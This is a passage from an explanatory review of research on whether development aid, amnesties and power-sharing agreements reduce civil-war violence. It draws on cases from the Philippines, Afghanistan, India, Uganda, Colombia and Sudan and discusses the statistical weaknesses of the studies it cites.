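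Crost and colleagues think visibility explains much of the difference between the programmes. Village meetings and building sites are easy to attack, while bank transfers are almost invisible. The cash also gave families something to lose. A Philippine official described wives in Basilan province who pressed their husbands to hand in their guns because they feared the weapons would link them to rebels and end the family's payments.

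### Territorial control and outside fighters

Aid in Afghanistan had little average effect on violence. *Violence and development assistance in Afghanistan* (Chou 2012) found no overall reduction from any of three programmes, including CERP. Small CERP projects that depended on civilians sharing information did seem somewhat effective, however. This is close to what Berman and colleagues' model predicts.

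An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects in different places. Sexton (2016), in *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency*, used random variation in how the US administered some of its counterinsurgency aid. Aid reduced insurgent violence in districts that pro-government forces already controlled but increased it in contested districts, where rebels are close enough to attack projects and still have influence to lose. Sexton also found that the effect depended on the type of project and that larger shifts in the war could outweigh it.

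This result limits how far a government can use aid to gain control. Aid works best where troops have already established much of that control, and it can provoke attacks where the government most needs support.

The largest experiment in Afghanistan tested the National Solidarity Program, which gave villages up to $60,000 each for irrigation, roads and other works, and required them to elect councils with equal numbers of men and women. In a trial from 2007 to 2011, half of 500 villages in ten districts received the programme. *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov 2025) found that violence fell and support for the government rose in the interior, but that violence increased near the Pakistani border.

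They attribute the difference to where the fighters came from. In the interior, most Taliban fighters were local and relied on villagers for food, shelter and information. Near the border, many came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan, so they could attack a popular project without losing anything they depended on. According to the American Economic Association's *Development programs in war zones* (2025), ethnicity, opium production and earlier violence did not explain the pattern.

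That interpretation deserves some caution because the lottery took place within districts. It can show that the programme's effects differed between places, but not why. Only two of the ten districts were near the border, and anything else they had in common could be responsible. In an earlier version of the study, *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, Beath and colleagues instead emphasised that the programme had no effect where violence was already high. They also counted incidents within 15 kilometres of each village. These areas would often overlap for neighbouring villages, which makes it harder to detect a difference between villages with and without the programme.

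Outside fighters also seem to have mattered in Niger, where the government randomly assigned cash transfers among nearly 4,000 villages over seven years. *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner 2024) found no overall reduction in violence. If anything, the transfers raised conflict events by 0.63 percentage points in the short term, and attacks by foreign rebel groups accounted for much of the increase. Cash is therefore not always safer than building projects, although the evidence from the Philippines might suggest that it is.

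*How US Military Aid Can Backfire* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2019) warns that aid which benefits only some residents of a war-torn community increases social tension and sometimes violence. An army that rewards the families who cooperate may get more information from them but also make their neighbours more hostile.

### When sabotage is worth it to rebels

A simple calculation can explain most of these opposite results. Rebels gain from attacking a project if the loss they expect from the project, multiplied by the chance that an attack will stop it, is greater than the harm they would suffer from attacking, including casualties and the anger of local people.

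| Project and attackers | Loss to rebels if it succeeds | Chance that an attack stops it | Expected saving | Cost of attacking | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large works in a contested district | 60 | 50% | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Small works in a contested district | 20 | 50% | 10 | 15 | No |
| Large works in a government-held district | 60 | 50% | 30 | 40 | No |
| Cash by bank transfer, local rebels | 60 | 10% | 6 | 15 | No |
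| Cash by bank transfer, outside fighters | 60 | 10% | 6 | 5 | Yes |

Advance notice makes sabotage easier. KALAHI-CIDSS announced its plans six months ahead, while CERP projects in Iraq were often small and accompanied army patrols. Crost and colleagues suggest that Iraqi insurgents had little time to prepare.

By this calculation, rebels have most reason to attack the projects that would harm them most, so an increase in violence at the start of a project can be a sign that it would have worked. It can equally be a sign that the project was worth robbing, so officials who treat every attack as proof of success will not find out when a programme has failed.

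### Guaranteed work in India

India's rural employment guarantee is a better test of whether jobs reduce rebellion. The scheme promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. The government began it in 2006 in the poorest districts, some of which had a long-running Maoist insurgency, and later extended it to the rest.

Khanna and Zimmermann (2017), in *Guns and Butter?*, compared districts on either side of the cut-off that decided which got the scheme first. Violence rose in the short term, as it had in the Philippines. But in India much of the increase came from police operations against the Maoists, along with Maoist attacks on civilians. This would make sense if villagers had begun to give the police information and the Maoists were punishing suspected informers. Measuring only total violence would hide the fact that the state had the initiative in India, while the rebels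 had it in the Philippines.

Over a longer period the scheme seems to have reduced violence, at least in some places. Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur (2017), in *(When) Do Antipoverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, found a decline mainly in states with enough administrative capacity to run it well. Where officials can't deliver the promised work, the scheme doesn't provide a wage that people would lose by joining the rebels.

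The best evidence for the wage mechanism comes from bad harvests. In *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, Fetzer (2020) showed that poor monsoon rains led to more conflict before the workfare scheme began, and that this link weakened afterwards. Unlike a fixed grant, the scheme provided more support in years when farming failed, because families could turn to it for paid work when rebels would otherwise find it easiest to recruit.

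### The dispute over food aid

Studies of whole countries have more trouble separating the effects of aid from the reasons for giving it, because donors send food to places at war. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, looked for variation in aid that was unrelated to conditions in the recipient countries. When American farmers had a large wheat harvest, the US government bought more surplus and shipped more food abroad the following year. Aid rose more for countries that regularly received American food than for occasional recipients.

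Nunn and Qian instrumented for food aid with the size of the previous year's harvest multiplied by how regularly a country received aid. Their data covered 125 countries from 1971 to 2006. They concluded that food aid makes civil conflict more common and longer, though it has no clear effect on whether a conflict starts. The resource mechanism could explain this result, since armed groups can steal food on its way to the hungry.

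*Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict* (Christian and Barrett 2017) showed that the method can find such an effect where none exists. US wheat production and conflict in the countries that received food aid most regularly both rose and later fell during the period, but the two trends could have unrelated causes.

Suppose that aid to regular recipients rises from 20 to 40 units, while the share of them in conflict rises from 10 to 20 per cent because of Cold War rivalries. Aid to occasional recipients rises from 5 to 10 units, and the share of them in conflict stays at 10 per cent. The method would attribute the extra 10 points of conflict to the extra 15 units of aid, although aid did not cause it. If both series rise once and fall once over the 36 years of data, they provide little more than one observation of aid and conflict moving together.

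Christian and Barrett tested this by randomly shuffling food aid figures among recipient countries, so that the aid assigned to a country could not have affected its conflicts. The method still produced estimates that aid increased conflict. It did the same with simulated data in which they had made aid reduce conflict.

They did not show that food aid is harmless. Militias do steal food, and the true effect of aid on conflict could be positive, negative or zero. But Nunn and Qian's estimate is no longer good evidence that food aid prolongs wars. Crost and colleagues cited that estimate in support of their Philippine results, which now have less support.

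### Welfare spending, coercion and trustworthy institutions

Regular government social spending differs from aid projects delivered alongside army patrols. In *Can States Buy Peace?*, Taydas and Peksen (2012) compared countries between 1975 and 2005 and found that civil conflict was less likely to begin where governments spent more on education, health and social security. They found no such relationship for military spending or total public spending.

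This fits both gratitude and the wage mechanism, but other explanations are possible. Governments that can run a pension system usually also have competent police and reliable records. A government that expects a rebellion may also move money from schools to the army, in which case low welfare spending would be a response to the threat of conflict rather than a cause of it.

In *Coercion, Co-optation, or Cooperation?*, Fjelde and de Soysa (2009) test three explanations of civil peace against each other, using data from 1961 to 2004. A state might keep the peace by force, by spending on its people, or through institutions that people trust enough to obey willingly. The result depends a good deal on how they measured each of these.

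| Explanation | Measure | Main weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The state's success in extracting taxes | A state can tax well without a strong army, and many people pay willingly |
| Co-optation | Government spending as a share of the economy | Includes money that never reaches potential rebels |
| Trustworthy institutions | The share of money that people keep in banks rather than as cash | Also reflects inflation and how many people have access to a bank |

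The last measure, contract-intensive money, is the share of a country's money supply that people don't hold as cash. If the money supply is 100 and people hold 20 of it as cash, the score is (100 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.8. The reasoning is that a bank deposit is a contract, and people leave money in banks only if they expect the bank to repay them and the state to enforce the debt.

Fjelde and de Soysa found that spending and trustworthy institutions predicted peace better than coercive capacity did. The finding on coercion is the least secure because they measured it by tax collection, which is a poor indicator of how well an army can find and defeat rebels. The finding on spending is also in tension with that of Taydas and Peksen, who found no benefit from public spending in general.

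The finding on institutions fits the evidence that capable parliaments and independent courts reduce the risk of war. It also covers whether ordinary people rely on contracts in daily life, which those studies leave out. But people who fear a war withdraw their savings. If depositors took out another 15 in the year before a rebellion, the score in the example would drop from 0.8 to 0.65, and a researcher would see distrust followed by war even though the expectation of war had caused the distrust.

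### Reviews and the end of American aid

In *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?*, Zürcher (2017) reviewed 19 studies of aid within countries at war. He concluded that aid was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and that it reduced violence only in fairly secure areas. Violence increased because rebels stole aid or sabotaged projects. Results from the later trials in Niger and Afghanistan are broadly consistent with this, though the Afghan trial suggests that how much fighters depend on local people may matter more than how violent an area has been.

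Sexton and Zürcher reached a similar conclusion in a later study. Staniland (2023), in *foreign aid can improve human development but rarely meaningfully brings political stabilization*, welcomed the study and argued that aid had always been secondary to the larger politics of these wars. He guessed that aid attracted so much research partly because officials could act on the results, since an army can run more local projects but can't change the ethnic make-up of the Iraqi state.

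The newest evidence is from the abrupt closure of USAID, the American aid agency. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) found that violence then spiked more in African regions that had received more USAID money per head. This need not contradict the studies in which new projects provoked attacks. Rebels sabotage a project to prevent it from weakening them, and that motive may fade once the project has been running for years. By then, local people depend on the jobs and clinics, and losing them suddenly can make fighting or looting more attractive.

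Aid therefore seems able to reduce violence modestly where the government already has control, the projects are small or hard to attack, and the rebels need local support. Most of these studies count attacks over a few months or years, and none of the local trials shows that aid ended a rebellion. Aid is a poor substitute for a settlement, and large projects in contested territory are likely to need protection in their early stages.

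## Amnesty offers to rebels

Governments use aid programmes to win over the civilians around the rebels, but they offer amnesty to the fighters themselves. OHCHR's *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2009), a guide from the UN human rights office, defines an amnesty as a legal measure that bars prosecution for past acts or cancels liability that a court has already established. It never covers later crimes. An amnesty seldom addresses what the rebels are fighting for, so on its own it is barely a concession, though governments often offer one alongside it.

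A pardon is narrower than an amnesty because it frees a convicted person from all or part of a sentence but leaves the conviction in place. A person offered a reduced sentence still faces a court and some punishment. A government can also choose not to prosecute, which leaves its successors free to do so. In *Terrorists versus rebels*, Rosenberg (2024) describes how Mali's authorities suspended efforts to hold some prominent rebel leaders accountable during the peace negotiations of 2012 to 2017, and calls this implicit amnesty.

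Governments grant amnesties at very different times. PeaceRep's *Amnesties* (2026), which summarises research led by Queen's University Belfast, covers 318 of them in 94 countries from 1990 to 2023.

| When the government granted the amnesty | Share | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| During fighting, with no link to peace talks | 44% | To weaken the rebels by persuading fighters to surrender |
| As a step towards talks | 6% | To let rebel negotiators attend without fear of arrest |
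| During talks | 14% | To build confidence |
| Under a comprehensive peace agreement | 23% | To carry out what the parties agreed |
| After such an agreement | 12% | To add protection that the agreement left out |

Of these amnesties, 52 per cent were unconditional. The rest required people to do something in return, such as surrender, disarm or renounce violence. Only 13 per cent of all the amnesties required them to help establish the truth, cooperate with justice or contribute to reparations.

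### Why an amnesty might end one war and invite another

A fighter who expects prison has a reason to keep fighting even when the war is going badly. Suppose a fighter values going home free at 70, staying in the bush at 40 and prison at 10. Without an amnesty, the fighter stays. If the government offers one and the fighter thinks it will hold with probability *q*, surrender is worth 10 + 60*q*, which beats fighting only if *q* is above 50 per cent. A commander who also values going free at 70, but faces life in prison, worth 0, and lives better in the bush, at 56, needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. On these numbers, an offer that both think is 50 to 80 per cent likely to hold would persuade foot soldiers to surrender but not commanders.

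Rebels have some reason to doubt that an amnesty will last. Argentina's government passed amnesty laws in the 1980s, its Congress annulled them in 2003, and its Supreme Court upheld the annulment two years later. Chilean judges have interpreted a Pinochet-era amnesty so narrowly that cases went ahead despite it. These amnesties covered the crimes of former military regimes, but a rebel leader could draw the same lesson. This is the commitment problem again, with the rebel's own liberty at stake, and it is worse when fighters must disarm first.

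The opposing concern is that amnesties encourage rebellion by reducing the losses rebels expect from defeat. Suppose a group has a 10 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at −20. Rebelling is then worth 10 − 18 = −8, so the group stays at peace. If it expects an amnesty to cancel the loss from defeat half the time, rebelling is worth 10 − 9 = 1. However, an amnesty cannot undo deaths, so if the risk of being killed accounts for 15 of the 20 and prison for only 5, the same expectation raises the value of rebelling only to about −6, and the group still stays at peace.

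### What happens after governments grant amnesties

Dancy's *Deals with the Devil* (2018) tested these ideas on all amnesties enacted in internal wars since 1946, matching cases with similar conflict histories to reduce selection bias. Only amnesties that followed the end of fighting helped resolve civil wars. They worked better as part of a peace agreement, and amnesties that gave immunity for serious human rights violations had no observable pacifying effect.

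About 60 per cent of the 297 amnesty laws in the data came during fighting, according to Dancy's summary, *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*. These amnesties were associated with longer wars. Before matching, the odds that a war ended in a given year were about 68 per cent lower if the government had granted an amnesty during the fighting. Dancy thinks rebels see such offers as a trick or a sign of weakness. But governments also grant them more often in the most intense wars, which are the hardest to end, and matching on intensity and a few other traits removes only part of that bias. Some amnesties may also be misclassified, since one that ended a war within weeks could easily enter the data as one granted at the war's end.

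The estimates below for amnesties after the fighting come from Dancy's models without matching. The matched results differ only slightly in size. The models cover 148 returns to war.

| Type of amnesty after fighting | Risk of renewed war, compared with no amnesty | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Covers serious violations | 47% lower | 74% lower to 5% higher |
| Does not cover them | 53% lower | 73% lower to 19% lower |
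| Part of a peace agreement | 65% lower | 83% lower to 28% lower |
| Outside a peace agreement | 38% lower | 66% lower to 13% higher |

The first two estimates are nearly the same. The one for amnesties that cover atrocities just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, partly because there are fewer such amnesties. The data therefore don't establish that forgiving atrocities helps keep the peace, but they are also a weak basis for telling mediators that it doesn't. The difference between the last two rows is larger but could also be due to chance, and a peace agreement usually contains much besides an amnesty.

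Dancy cites Mozambique's 1992 amnesty as one that may have worked and the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2009 amnesty as one that did not. There is also some evidence that repeated amnesties teach rebels they can fight with little punishment, since each earlier amnesty is associated with about a one-third higher risk of renewed war. But countries where war keeps recurring would accumulate amnesties even if rebels learned nothing from them.

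Daniels (2020), in *How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination*, is more favourable to amnesties during fighting. The study covers pairs of governments and rebel groups from 1975 to 2011 and distinguishes between negotiated settlements, victories by either side and reductions in conflict. Amnesty could lead to a settlement and could also give the government a military advantage. Its strongest effect came from easing the commitment problem, not from rewarding fighters who gave up. The terms that protect rebels after they disarm therefore seem to matter more than the appeal of the offer itself.

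The two studies disagree less than they seem to. An amnesty that draws away a third of a group's fighters helps the government, but the war may go on for years, and the amnesty would then count as a failure in a study of whether wars end. Selection could also exaggerate how much a military advantage helps an amnesty succeed. In *Stick Then Carrot* (2021), Daniels argues that governments should grant amnesties when they are winning. If they do, some of the groups that collapse after an amnesty were about to collapse anyway.

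An amnesty can also reduce one kind of violence without removing the sources of income behind it. Nigeria offered militants in the oil-producing Niger Delta an amnesty in 2009 as part of a peace deal. Rexer and Hvinden (2020) found in *Delta boys* that attacks on the oil sector fell sharply after the deal while the black market in stolen oil kept growing.

Research on recurring conflict suggests that some prosecution can coexist with peace. Payne and coauthors, writing for the World Bank, report less renewed violence where former enemies jointly rewrote the basic rules of the state. They add that trials of middle- and low-ranking people from all sides may indicate that the leaders were sincere about the agreement they signed. If so, those leaders might have kept the peace without any trials. A review by CVT, an organisation that supports torture survivors, raises the same problem for the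 whole literature, noting that countries that adopt such measures may already be more committed to peace.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns preventing a first rebellion, because there is little to forgive before one begins. Dancy's and Daniels's samples begin with groups that are already fighting, and the studies of recurrence begin after a war has stopped. Governments do sometimes amnesty political prisoners and non-violent dissidents, which might keep some movements peaceful, but none of these studies tests that. At most, they point to a possible bad effect on prevention, that potential rebels elsewhere see an amnesty and expect one too.

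### Whether foreign courts weaken the offer

A national amnesty does not bind the International Criminal Court (ICC), nor foreign courts that claim jurisdiction over atrocities wherever they happen, so a government can promise a rebel leader safety only from its own prosecutors. One would expect this to make leaders hold out. Prorok, in a doctoral dissertation on a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, found that wars were less likely to end, and leaders less likely to make concessions, when leaders could expect to be punished for the war and so had reason to gamble on a late victory. This is only indirect evidence about international prosecution, because the punishment need not come from a court.

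The threat of prosecution may also have the opposite effect, making rebels abroad more willing to go home under an amnesty. *Crumbling Safe Havens* (Kim 2026) points out that many rebel groups operate from foreign territory, where the ICC and foreign prosecutors have made them less safe. Groups that operated abroad and faced this legal risk were more likely to obtain amnesty, and amnesty provisions became more common as the risk of prosecution rose in host countries. Kim's earlier paper, *The Narrowing Path* (2024), found that international justice had also reduced the places to which rebel leaders implicated in atrocities could flee. These findings help explain who gets an amnesty, but they do not show that the amnesties worked or that the wars ended sooner.

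OHCHR cites the indictment of Slobodan Milošević as evidence that prosecution need not prolong a war. The Yugoslavia tribunal charged him in May 1999, during negotiations over Kosovo, and he agreed to withdraw Serbian forces shortly afterwards. But NATO was bombing Serbia at the time, so the case shows at most that an indictment did not prevent a deal under heavy military pressure. The literature is divided, and the safest reading seems to be that of Broache, who studied the same tribunal and concludes that there is no necessary or simple trade-off between peace and justice. Broache also concludes that researchers should pay more attention to the timing of investigations, indictments and arrest warrants.

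### Uganda and Colombia

Uganda made about as broad an offer as a government can. Its *Amnesty Act* (2000) protected people from prosecution and punishment if they had fought, collaborated with rebels or committed any other crime to further the rebellion. In return, they had to report to the authorities, renounce the rebellion and hand over their weapons, but they did not have to say what they had done.

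Many people accepted. Nile Post's *Over 28,340 Former Insurgents Granted Amnesty Since 2000* cites Amnesty Commission figures showing that 13,605 came from the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a group notorious for abducting children, and 6,580 from the West Nile Bank Front. The figures don't show how many would have left without the Act, because the army was also pressing the LRA hard. The LRA is also a poor test of whether amnesty encourages rebellion. Conciliation Resources' *Local partners voice concerns over lapse of Uganda's Amnesty Act* describes more than 12,000 of those who benefited as former abductees, who had not weighed the likely punishment before joining.

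The amnesty proved less secure than the Act's wording suggested. The ICC issued warrants for the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, and four of his commanders in 2005, and Kony stayed away from the signing of a final peace agreement in 2008. The government let the central part of the Act lapse in 2012, partly on the grounds that the rebellions were over and that the Act violated Ugandan and other laws, then restored it the next year. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not protect people who had committed grave crimes against civilians. In 2024 a Ugandan court sentenced Thomas Kwoyelo, an LRA commander who had applied for amnesty, to 40 years in prison. Thousands of ordinary fighters kept their amnesty, but Kwoyelo met the outcome that made commanders in the example above wary of relying on such offers.

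After the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, Colombia's Congress passed an amnesty for rebellion and related political crimes that excluded atrocities such as kidnapping, torture and extrajudicial killing. Those cases go to a court called the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, which gives reduced sentences to defendants who admit their crimes. People who tell the full truth early receive five to eight years of restorative work with restrictions on their movement. Those who confess late can spend the same period in prison, and those who deny everything and are convicted at trial face up to 20 years.

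The court issued its first sentences in September 2025. Seven former FARC leaders received the maximum of eight years' restorative work for a policy of kidnapping that had more than 21,000 victims. Days later, the court sentenced 12 former soldiers for murdering civilians and presenting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Its mandate runs into the 2030s and most of its large cases have yet to produce sentences, so in late 2026 it is too early to know whether the scheme will satisfy victims or hold former fighters to the deal. Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, returned to arms in 2019 and accused the state of betraying the agreement. His return may also reflect how far the government carried out the rest of the agreement, so it does not clearly show how well the scheme's conditions work.

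### Amnesty for atrocities

The moral objection to amnesty is that victims have a claim to justice that the government has no right to trade away. The United Nations has made this its policy and will not endorse a peace agreement that promises amnesty for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity or gross violations of human rights. OHCHR adds a practical argument, that impunity encourages further abuse. Its main example is Sierra Leone's 1999 Lomé agreement, whose amnesty neither ended the war nor deterred new atrocities. But the war might also have continued without an amnesty, so this one case doesn't show that refusing one would have saved lives.

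The law on amnesties is less settled than the UN's policy. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions encourages amnesties for people who took part in internal wars, and PeaceRep notes that states have consistently rejected treaty bans on amnesties for serious violations. Only 28 of the 120 amnesty commitments in peace agreements from 1990 to 2024 excluded genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, though state practice doesn't show whether such amnesties are justified. But in 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against an amnesty that had followed El Salvador's negotiated peace.

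Defenders of amnesty usually argue that it saves people whom a longer war would kill. This argument depends on evidence that amnesties shorten wars or prevent their return. That evidence is weak for amnesties offered during fighting and better for those offered afterwards. Lenta considers another argument, addressed to people who think wrongdoers deserve punishment whatever the consequences. Giving lower-ranking perpetrators amnesty in exchange for testimony against their superiors, as in some plea bargains, may increase the total amount of deserved punishment imposed. This can justify some conditional amnesties, but not unconditional ones, which make up about half of those on record.

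*Negotiating amnesties, peace and justice* describes a proposed treaty that would write a similar distinction into law. Peace agreements that went through its procedure would be presumed legal. A majority of member states could withhold that presumption from an amnesty for atrocities if they found that it was not needed to end or prevent war, or that it lacked proper accountability conditions. Rebel leaders would then know before they disarmed whether other governments accepted the terms, but the procedure would not stop their own government from breaking its word.

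## Power-sharing settlements after civil war

Power-sharing consists of rules or practices that guarantee rival groups a part in the government, the army, the territory or the economy. Mediators routinely propose it. Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, reports that the United Nations keeps a power-sharing expert on its standby mediation team. Weaker parties fear that others will exploit or marginalise them later, and this fear drives the commitment problem. Papagianni (2007), in *Power-sharing*, explains that the guarantees are meant to reassure these parties.

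### Offices, armies, regions and revenue

Sudan's 2005 agreement with its southern rebels contained all four kinds of power-sharing.

| Kind | What the parties share or divide | Example from Sudan |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Cabinet posts, seats in parliament, vetoes | The rebels received the first vice-presidency and 28 per cent of the seats in the national parliament |
| Military | Posts in the army, police or security ministries | Some army units had equal numbers of soldiers from each side |
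| Territorial | Powers of government, by region | The south had its own government and parliament |
| Economic | Revenue or control of economic institutions | The southern government received about half the net revenue from southern oil |

The kinds of power-sharing support each other. Without the oil money, the southern government would have depended on its former enemy to pay its staff. Mueller and Rauh point out that diplomats tend to use "power-sharing" more narrowly, to mean a joint government of the former enemies.

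Some agreements promise offices to particular people, while others set rules that still apply after those people leave office. The Democratic Republic of Congo's settlement made two rebel leaders vice-presidents in 2003 until elections could be held. One of them, Jean-Pierre Bemba, lost the presidential election in 2006, and his guards fought the army in Kinshasa in March 2007. Burundi's 2005 constitution instead barred any ethnic group from supplying more than half of the army, whoever commanded it. A post can win over a commander quickly, but it gives the commander's followers little and loses its value when it ends.

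Parties to peace agreements do not always share power as promised. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power-sharing*, cite an estimate by Jarstad and Nilsson that parties carry out about 75 per cent of the political pacts in peace agreements, 55 per cent of the territorial ones and 34.5 per cent of the military ones. Military pacts are probably carried out least often because merging two armies takes much longer than appointing a minister and leaves each side less able to defend itself if the other cheats.

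Rivals can also share power without a rule that requires it. Switzerland's constitution doesn't require the broad coalitions that govern the country, and Nigeria's politicians have had an informal arrangement since 1999 to alternate the presidency between northerners and southerners.

### Whether more sharing brings longer peace

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Using survival analysis, which can include settlements that were still holding when the data ended, they found that peace tended to last longer when a settlement contained more of the four kinds of power-sharing. They reached a similar conclusion in *Crafting Peace* (2007), which covers negotiated settlements up to 1999.

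One plausible reason is that each guarantee is a backup for the others. If a president dismisses the rebels' ministers, the rebels still have officers in the army and a region to fall back on.

But 38 settlements are a small sample for this purpose, with fewer than eight on average for each possible number of kinds of power-sharing, from none to four. Enemies who already want peace may also find it easier to agree on several kinds, and their peace would then last longer whatever they had signed. The bias could run the other way if mediators add guarantees where the parties trust each other least.

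The finding also concerns what the parties signed, not whether they carried it out. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003), a separate study of 16 agreements with military provisions, found better prospects for peace where the parties fully carried out those provisions. This result has the same weakness, because leaders who intend to fight again have little reason to merge their armies.

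Other researchers have found no benefit from power-sharing. Pospieszna and Schneider's *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"* (2013) finds that how a war ended explained which countries adopted power-sharing, and that power-sharing did not prevent the war from returning. Selection bias may account for some of this disagreement, because governments tend to share power where they expect conflict. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds that power-sharing works much better than its reputation suggests once the analysis allows for this tendency.

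### Shares of power and limits on power

In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) distinguish three types of power-sharing arrangement. Inclusive arrangements give groups a place in central decisions, for example through reserved cabinet posts or a veto. Dispersive arrangements hand decisions to regional governments. Constraining arrangements limit what anyone in power can do, for example through civil liberties protected by independent courts. Using worldwide data on first and repeated civil wars, they conclude that only constraining arrangements make war less likely.

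They argue that the other two types mainly benefit political elites. A rebel leader who becomes a minister gains a salary and some influence, but a villager tortured by the police gains nothing from having a minister of the same ethnicity. A court that stops the torture removes one of the villager's reasons to join a rebellion. This is consistent with the evidence that indiscriminate violence can lead people to join rebellions, and with the finding that elections reduce the risk of civil war only where parliaments are capable or courts are independent.

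Hartzell and Hoddie's four kinds of power-sharing don't include independent courts, so the conclusion doesn't directly contradict them. One could object that an independent court isn't a form of power-sharing, since it protects everyone without giving any group a share of power.

It is less clear how much constraining arrangements can help just after a civil war. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) report in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* that inclusive arrangements are common after conflicts. They find that constraining arrangements are comparatively rare in countries with a current or recent civil war and are closely associated with electoral democracy. Most of the evidence for constraints therefore comes from countries unlike those where mediators negotiate settlements. Independent courts may also depend on peace rather than help produce it.

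Bormann and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2016 study, write that its results had an important exception, because inclusive arrangements did help in societies that had recently been at war. If so, the better average performance of courts is no reason for a mediator to reject a coalition government. Coalitions and courts may also suit different stages, since enemies can form a coalition within weeks but need years to build courts they trust.

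### How rules affect conflict through practice

Bormann and colleagues suspected that studies of power-sharing disagree because most relate power-sharing rules directly to war or peace without examining whether the rules lead rivals to share power. The rules might fail to do so, as with Angola's 1991 agreement, or rivals might share power and still fight, as in Lebanon in 1975.

They combined data on formal rules from 1975 to 2010 with the Ethnic Power Relations data on which groups actually held power. They used one regression to estimate how rules change practice, and another to estimate how rules and practice affect the start of ethnic conflict. Together, the two regressions separate the part of a rule's effect that works through practice from the part that doesn't.

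In an invented example, a rule that requires coalitions raises the share of ethnic groups in government by 30 percentage points. Each 10-point increase lowers the yearly risk of rebellion by excluded groups by 0.4 points but raises the risk of fighting between coalition partners by 0.3. The rule therefore reduces the risk of rebellion by 1.2 points and increases the risk of fighting between partners by 0.9. Researchers who counted all civil wars together would find a net reduction of only 0.3 points and might conclude that the rule had no effect.

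Inclusive rules brought more groups into government, which made rebellion by excluded groups less likely and infighting more likely. There was less evidence that the rules affected conflict in other ways, such as by making people more confident about the future.

The method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both power-sharing practice and conflict. If a country's leaders get on well, that alone might explain why it obeys its power-sharing rules and stays at peace. The data also include countries that have never had a civil war, where sharing power is presumably easier.

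Rohner and Mueller's *Can power-sharing foster peace?* studies Northern Ireland's 26 district councils between 1973 and 2001, where sharing power among the main groups reduced violence. Comparing councils within one conflict avoids many of the differences between countries, but a council could share power without asking any armed group to disarm.

### Agreements compared with similar danger

Mueller and Rauh made the most systematic attempt to separate the effect of power-sharing agreements from the danger that leads governments to sign them. Almost 90 per cent of these agreements fail to stop violence completely, but that figure does not show how much violence there would have been without them.

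One study matched peace agreements from the PA-X database for 1989 to 2020 with monthly records of deaths from organised violence in more than 170 countries. Over 440 of the agreements included some form of power-sharing. PA-X classes 73 of them as comprehensive, meaning the parties agreed on the main issues in an attempt to resolve the whole conflict. All 73 mention the security sector, over 80 per cent include political power-sharing, and close to 70 per cent cover reform of the justice system.

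To find suitable comparisons, Mueller and Rauh forecast how much violence each country would suffer over the next 12 months, using only its past violence. Agreements were very rare after an average forecast, but about 6 per cent of the forecasts with the highest intensity were followed by one within three months. They then randomly assigned imaginary agreements to countries that had not signed one, at the same rate as real agreements for each level of risk. Because that rate was zero at most levels, peaceful countries such as Sweden dropped out. The remaining countries with real agreements could then be compared with countries that had faced similar risk but had only imaginary ones.

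The last step was a difference-in-differences comparison of the real agreements with the imaginary ones. The table gives average effects from the April 2023 version, which came a year before the article was published. The percentages in the last column are approximate because they are converted from estimates on a logarithmic scale.

| Agreements | Months compared before and after signing | Number of agreements | Change in the chance of any deaths in a month | Margin of error, in points | Change in the number of deaths |
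|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 135 | 2 points lower | 8 lower to 4 higher | 13% lower |
| All | 12 | 71 | 9 points lower | 18 lower to 1 higher | 29% lower |
| All | 18 | 47 | 12 points lower | 25 lower to 1 higher | 35% lower |
| Comprehensive | 6 | 59 | 7 points lower | 15 lower to 1 higher | 33% lower |
| Comprehensive | 12 | 47 | 14 points lower | 24 lower to 5 lower | 52% lower |
| Comprehensive | 18 | 44 | 14 points lower | 24 lower to 4 lower | 59% lower |

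Violence fell within a month of signing, and the effect of comprehensive agreements then grew. A year after signing, the chance of any deaths in a month was about 20 percentage points lower and the number of deaths nearly 60 per cent lower. These reductions are larger than those in the table because the table averages over the whole period after signing. Economic Policy's *Power-sharing agreements*, a summary for general readers, presents these figures as the effect of power-sharing agreements in general, though the paper reports them for comprehensive ones.

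The growth in the effect over time could have been misleading, because the longer comparisons leave out agreements that were soon replaced. More than half of all agreements are amended or replaced within a year, and those that survive are likely to be more successful. When Mueller and Rauh included the replaced agreements, the effect still grew over time, though the reduction in the chance of any deaths was somewhat smaller.

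They also checked whether fighters had stepped up their attacks during the negotiations, which would exaggerate the fall afterwards. The results were similar when they matched countries on their risk four to six months before signing instead of in the last three months. They were also similar after controlling for peacekeepers, who often arrive after a comprehensive agreement.

Matching on forecasts can't fully account for a private decision to stop fighting. If two exhausted armies decide to make peace, they will probably sign an agreement and shoot less, and researchers can't detect that decision from past violence. Mueller and Rauh found that even forecasts based on millions of news articles overpredicted violence in the months before agreements. They interpret this as evidence that the agreements were positive surprises, but a secret decision to stop fighting would also have made the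 forecasts too high.

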